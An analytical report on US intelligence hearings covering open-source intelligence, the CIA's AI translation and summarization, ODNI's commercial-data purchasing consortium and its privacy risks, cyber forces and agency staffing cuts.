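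Scott Perry, a Pennsylvania Republican, raised cryptocurrency again in the House. China bans cryptocurrency mining, which uses large banks of computers to earn new coins, but Chinese-linked companies were mining in the United States. Perry described one site near intercontinental ballistic missiles. Microsoft had reported the site to the federal committee that reviews foreign investment. Perry did not name it, but his description fits a mine near Francis E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming. In May 2024, President Biden had ordered that mine's Chinese-owned operator to sell the land.

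Gabbard said she was "not fully aware and up to date" on the case and promised to look into it. She added that such activity near a military site was generally a concern because it could allow foreign intelligence collection. She had made no similar admission when Young asked about AI, but her 26-second answer to that question had not required her to know the details of a case.

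## The intelligence agencies' own technology: data, AI tools and staff

The hearings also touched on how the agencies acquire, organize and staff their own technology. Gabbard spoke about duplicate contracts, separate databases and the size of the workforce. She did not mention the agencies' use of AI in either public session, but two of her colleagues did. Ratcliffe described AI tools at the CIA, and General Haugh mentioned AI in a plan for the military's cyber forces.

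### The Wagner exchange

Ann Wagner, a Missouri Republican, chairs a new House subcommittee on open-source intelligence, which draws on publicly available material such as news reports and social media posts. She asked Ratcliffe what the biggest gap in collection on China had been under the previous administration. He named human spying first, then the processing of open-source information.

Wagner then asked whether open-source intelligence should become a primary discipline, and Ratcliffe "absolutely" agreed. He said it was the most cited material in the President's Daily Brief, the president's classified morning summary, but until recently its volume had discouraged other agencies from using it. According to Rev's House transcript, he said the CIA's Open Source Enterprise had pioneered the use of AI to sort this material as it arrives. The CIA can use the AI to give policymakers English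 summaries of material in more than 225 languages.

An analyst won't see an important post in Uyghur if the software ranks it too low, and one who reads only English can't tell if the software summarizes it wrongly. Ratcliffe gave no error rate and did not say how often a person checks the results. His answer is therefore good evidence that the CIA was using AI on a large scale, but almost no evidence of how well it worked.

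The "most cited" source also isn't necessarily the most valuable. Ratcliffe had told Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, that half of the CIA's critical analysis for the president came from surveillance under Section 702, which lets the agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad. Both claims can be true, because one item in the brief can draw on several sources.

Wagner complained that the agencies were buying data without coordinating, which she blamed on the lack of a clear leader for open-source intelligence. She asked Gabbard and Ratcliffe which agency should have primary responsibility for managing it, and why. Gabbard replied that ODNI was working on that problem, and that several agencies were "essentially wasting taxpayer dollars" by contracting separately for the same open-source and commercial data. When Wagner asked whether open-source intelligence should be a key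 discipline, Gabbard said yes. Wagner's time ran out before Ratcliffe could answer.

Gabbard never named an agency. Her answer lasted only half a minute, so she may not have had time, but choosing one would also have been awkward. Ratcliffe had just said that the CIA was the "functional manager" for open-source intelligence, while ODNI has its own Open Source Intelligence Executive. Gabbard talked instead about purchasing, which is a narrower matter because one office can buy data for all 18 agencies without deciding how they should collect public information, check it and train people to use it.

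Gabbard agreed that open-source work is a key discipline, which set her somewhat apart from Cotton, who had told the Senate hearing that the agencies' core mission was "stealing secrets". Her position also fitted her other comments on data. When French Hill, an Arkansas Republican, asked for combined records on known or suspected terrorists, Gabbard said the National Counterterrorism Center existed to provide one central vetting database, so that multiple systems would not produce different results.

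### Buying the same data twice

Commercially available information is data that anyone, including a government agency, can buy from private companies. It ranges from harmless data, such as the positions of cargo ships, to intimate data, such as the movements of a person's phone.

Suppose three agencies each pay $1 million a year for the same ship-tracking data and $200,000 to store their own copy. Together they spend $3.6 million. If one office negotiates a shared licence for $1.8 million and the data stay on the seller's computers, the government saves half. But if the office buys a $5 million licence for all 18 agencies and only the same three use it, the government spends more than before.

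ODNI knew of both kinds of waste. On 8 April 2025, 13 days after Gabbard answered Wagner, it invited companies to propose an Intelligence Community Data Consortium. In the solicitation, which appears in Intelligence Community News' *ODNI posts ICDC solicitation*, it criticised duplicate purchases and "exorbitantly priced enterprise contracts" for licences that agencies rarely used. Sellers also repackaged the same data in different ways, so agencies struggled to tell what each seller added.

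The consortium would pool the agencies' money, negotiate with sellers on their behalf and check that the agencies followed the rules on using the data. Analysts could send individual queries, use a seller's own platform or obtain data in bulk. Where possible, ODNI wanted "zero copy" access, which leaves the data with the seller and saves the cost of storing it again.

Gabbard was right that ODNI was working on the problem, but she had inherited the project. In August 2024, under the Biden administration, ODNI had asked companies how a "data co-op" could reduce the agencies' total spending on commercial and public data (ODNI, 2024). Congress was interested too. Bill Sponsor's list of section titles for a House bill, H.R. 5167, includes a requirement for defence intelligence agencies to avoid duplicate purchases and another on the efficient use of open-source intelligence.

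### The privacy objection

Pooling data makes it easier to use, which saves money but is also why critics object to pooling. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past phone locations from a phone company, but an agency that buys similar records from a data broker does so without going to a judge.

Combining purchased records makes them more intrusive. An advertising company may sell phone locations under code numbers instead of names. But if a phone is at the same house every night, property records can supply the owner's name, and the location history then shows which clinic, church or protest that person visited. When agencies buy data separately, an analyst might have to find out which one holds the property records and ask for them. A shared portal could remove that delay.

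The Intercept (2025) reviewed contract documents for the consortium and found that the portal would include the most sensitive class of commercial data, which users would eventually be able to analyse with large language models. Emile Ayoub, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, warned that AI makes it easier to identify people in supposedly anonymous data and to infer their beliefs and habits. The documents also provided for sentiment analysis, which tries to work out people's opinions from their words or behaviour. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued that this does not work and leads to discrimination, and worried that officials would trust wrong results. An agency could face both problems if one tool identified people accurately and another was wrong about their opinions.

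ODNI spokesperson Olivia Coleman replied that the office was streamlining inefficient processes, including "duplicative contracts to access existing data", and ensuring that it upheld Americans' civil liberties and Fourth Amendment rights. Gabbard had given Wagner a similar answer, but without the privacy assurance. Coleman did not answer The Intercept's questions about whether the platform would sell access to data on US citizens or how it would use AI.

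The agencies already had rules for commercially available information. ODNI's *Commercially Available Information Fact Sheet* (2024) describes a framework that adds to the limits set by the Constitution, the Privacy Act of 1974 and other existing rules. The Intelligence Community's *Commercially Available Information* page says that such data can reveal sensitive facts about individuals, but leaves each agency flexibility in handling the data. Agencies must assess where data came from and how sensitive it is. They must also keep records of how they use sensitive data, but only "to the extent practicable", and they can skip this in an emergency.

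ODNI could fairly argue that one buyer is easier to supervise than 18. But according to the documents, sellers would be partly responsible for judging whether their own data were sensitive, and they would have an incentive to say no because sensitive data come with more restrictions. The documents also suggest that agencies outside intelligence and defence would use the portal.

The agencies could get most of the savings without most of this risk. They can split the cost of phone-location data without letting every analyst search it or link it to other records. Saving money is therefore a good reason to buy the data jointly, but it does little to justify wider search access.

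When speaking to Wagner, Gabbard mentioned only the cost. She had shown concern for privacy in the Senate the day before, when she told Ted Budd that recent reforms to Section 702 had strengthened Americans' Fourth Amendment protections and that she would visit the NSA to see how the reforms worked in practice. Those reforms do not cover data that agencies buy.

### Data and AI since the hearings

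In September 2026, ODNI published its first report on how the agencies acquire commercial data. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, calls the report short but says it gave new figures on how much sensitive data the agencies buy, and some of the uses and costs. Sherman's main complaint is that federal law enforcement agencies, which also buy from data brokers, do not disclose as much. ODNI is also exploring a cloud-based platform for financial intelligence and supply-chain analysis. It expects the first deployment in 2027 or 2028, according to MeriTalk's *ODNI Seeks Industry Input on Economic Security Data Platform*.

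*DIA Expands AI, OSINT Efforts for Cyber Intelligence Missions* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency has expanded its use of AI and open-source material to support cyber intelligence and help analysts with growing volumes of data. In November 2026, hackers breached an unclassified system shared by the CIA and ODNI. A person familiar with the matter confirmed the breach, according to *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026), and a second person said that the disruption was over and had not affected classified systems. The two agencies use the network to gather open-source intelligence, according to *CIA hit by breach of open-source intelligence systems* (Carter, 2026). ODNI also planned to put the data consortium on unclassified systems, where a similar breach could expose a great deal of information about ordinary Americans.

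### Cyber Command 2.0 and radio spectrum

Haugh also led US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, asked him about Cyber Command 2.0, a plan to change how the military builds its cyber forces. Haugh said Congress had asked for a new model, and that he had recommended changes to how the Defense Department manages, develops and equips its cyber talent, "underpinned by compute and AI". Defense Secretary Hegseth had told him to go faster, and the department was about to begin work on the plan.

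Haugh didn't say whether the AI would find intruders, write attack code or help train recruits, but he treated computing power and AI, like skilled people, as things a cyber force needs. Gabbard said nothing comparable about the agencies she oversaw. President Trump dismissed Haugh in early April, little more than a week after the hearing.

Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, asked Gabbard about radio spectrum, the range of frequencies that carry wireless signals, which the agencies also depend on. He wanted to know how much of it the Defense Department could give up for commercial use without weakening the military. She passed the question to General Kruse, which was reasonable because it concerned the Defense Department. He offered details in the closed session. Ratcliffe had said more in the Senate, where he agreed with Rounds that the government could not share some parts of the spectrum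 with commercial users.

### Cuts to staff

Near the end of his questioning at the Senate hearing, Angus King asked why the administration was "deconstructing" the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) despite the threat assessment's repeated warnings of cyberattacks by China, Russia and Iran. He said the administration had fired 130 people and apparently dismantled CISA's work with states on elections and with companies on security. Gabbard answered that she did not believe any of the witnesses had insight into those staffing decisions. This was plausible, since CISA is part of the Department of Homeland Security.

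King then asked Gabbard to answer yes or no whether reducing the country's capacity to deal with such threats was in the national interest. According to Rev's Senate transcript, Gabbard said that Trump was focused on "effects" and that he and his team recognized that "more people doesn't necessarily always mean better effects". She said the changes were meant to return agencies to their core mission. King asked Haugh for his view, but Cotton said King's time had expired.

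Gabbard's principle is true, but it doesn't show whether these cuts were wise. Losing 130 people could make an agency more effective if they duplicated each other's work, but not if they were the people power companies call when they find an intruder. By her own account, Gabbard did not know enough about the decisions to say which had happened. She never argued that AI would let fewer people do the same work, though Ratcliffe's example of summarizing foreign languages would have helped her make that case the next day.

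In his opening remarks, Mark Warner of Virginia, the committee's senior Democrat, criticized the firing of recent hires without regard to merit. He said that a security clearance alone costs the government $20,000 to $40,000 and that training brings the investment in an intelligence officer to six figures, so officers were not interchangeable and the firings wasted money. He also warned that Chinese intelligence agencies were using social media to recruit people with clearances who had lost their jobs. Cotton praised the agencies' staff but blamed "bureaucratic bloat", excessive caution and misplaced priorities for leaving the country badly informed.

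In the House, Trent Kelly, a Mississippi Republican, raised staffing again, asking whether the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting group, had caused the agencies to lose people they needed. Ratcliffe said that nobody from DOGE had been to the CIA and that the impact was "zero". Patel said he had seen no negative effects at the FBI. Gabbard also said no, adding that DOGE had not been to ODNI, which was carrying out its own internal assessments.

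Kelly had asked about the whole intelligence community, but Gabbard supported her answer only with information about her own office. Even if DOGE was absent, there could still have been cuts, because agency leaders could push people out without Musk's help. Warner had said the day before that the administration was pushing out hundreds of intelligence officers.

Gabbard later applied what she had told King to her own staff. In August 2025 she announced ODNI 2.0, a plan to shrink the office by more than 40 percent by the end of September and save over $700 million a year.
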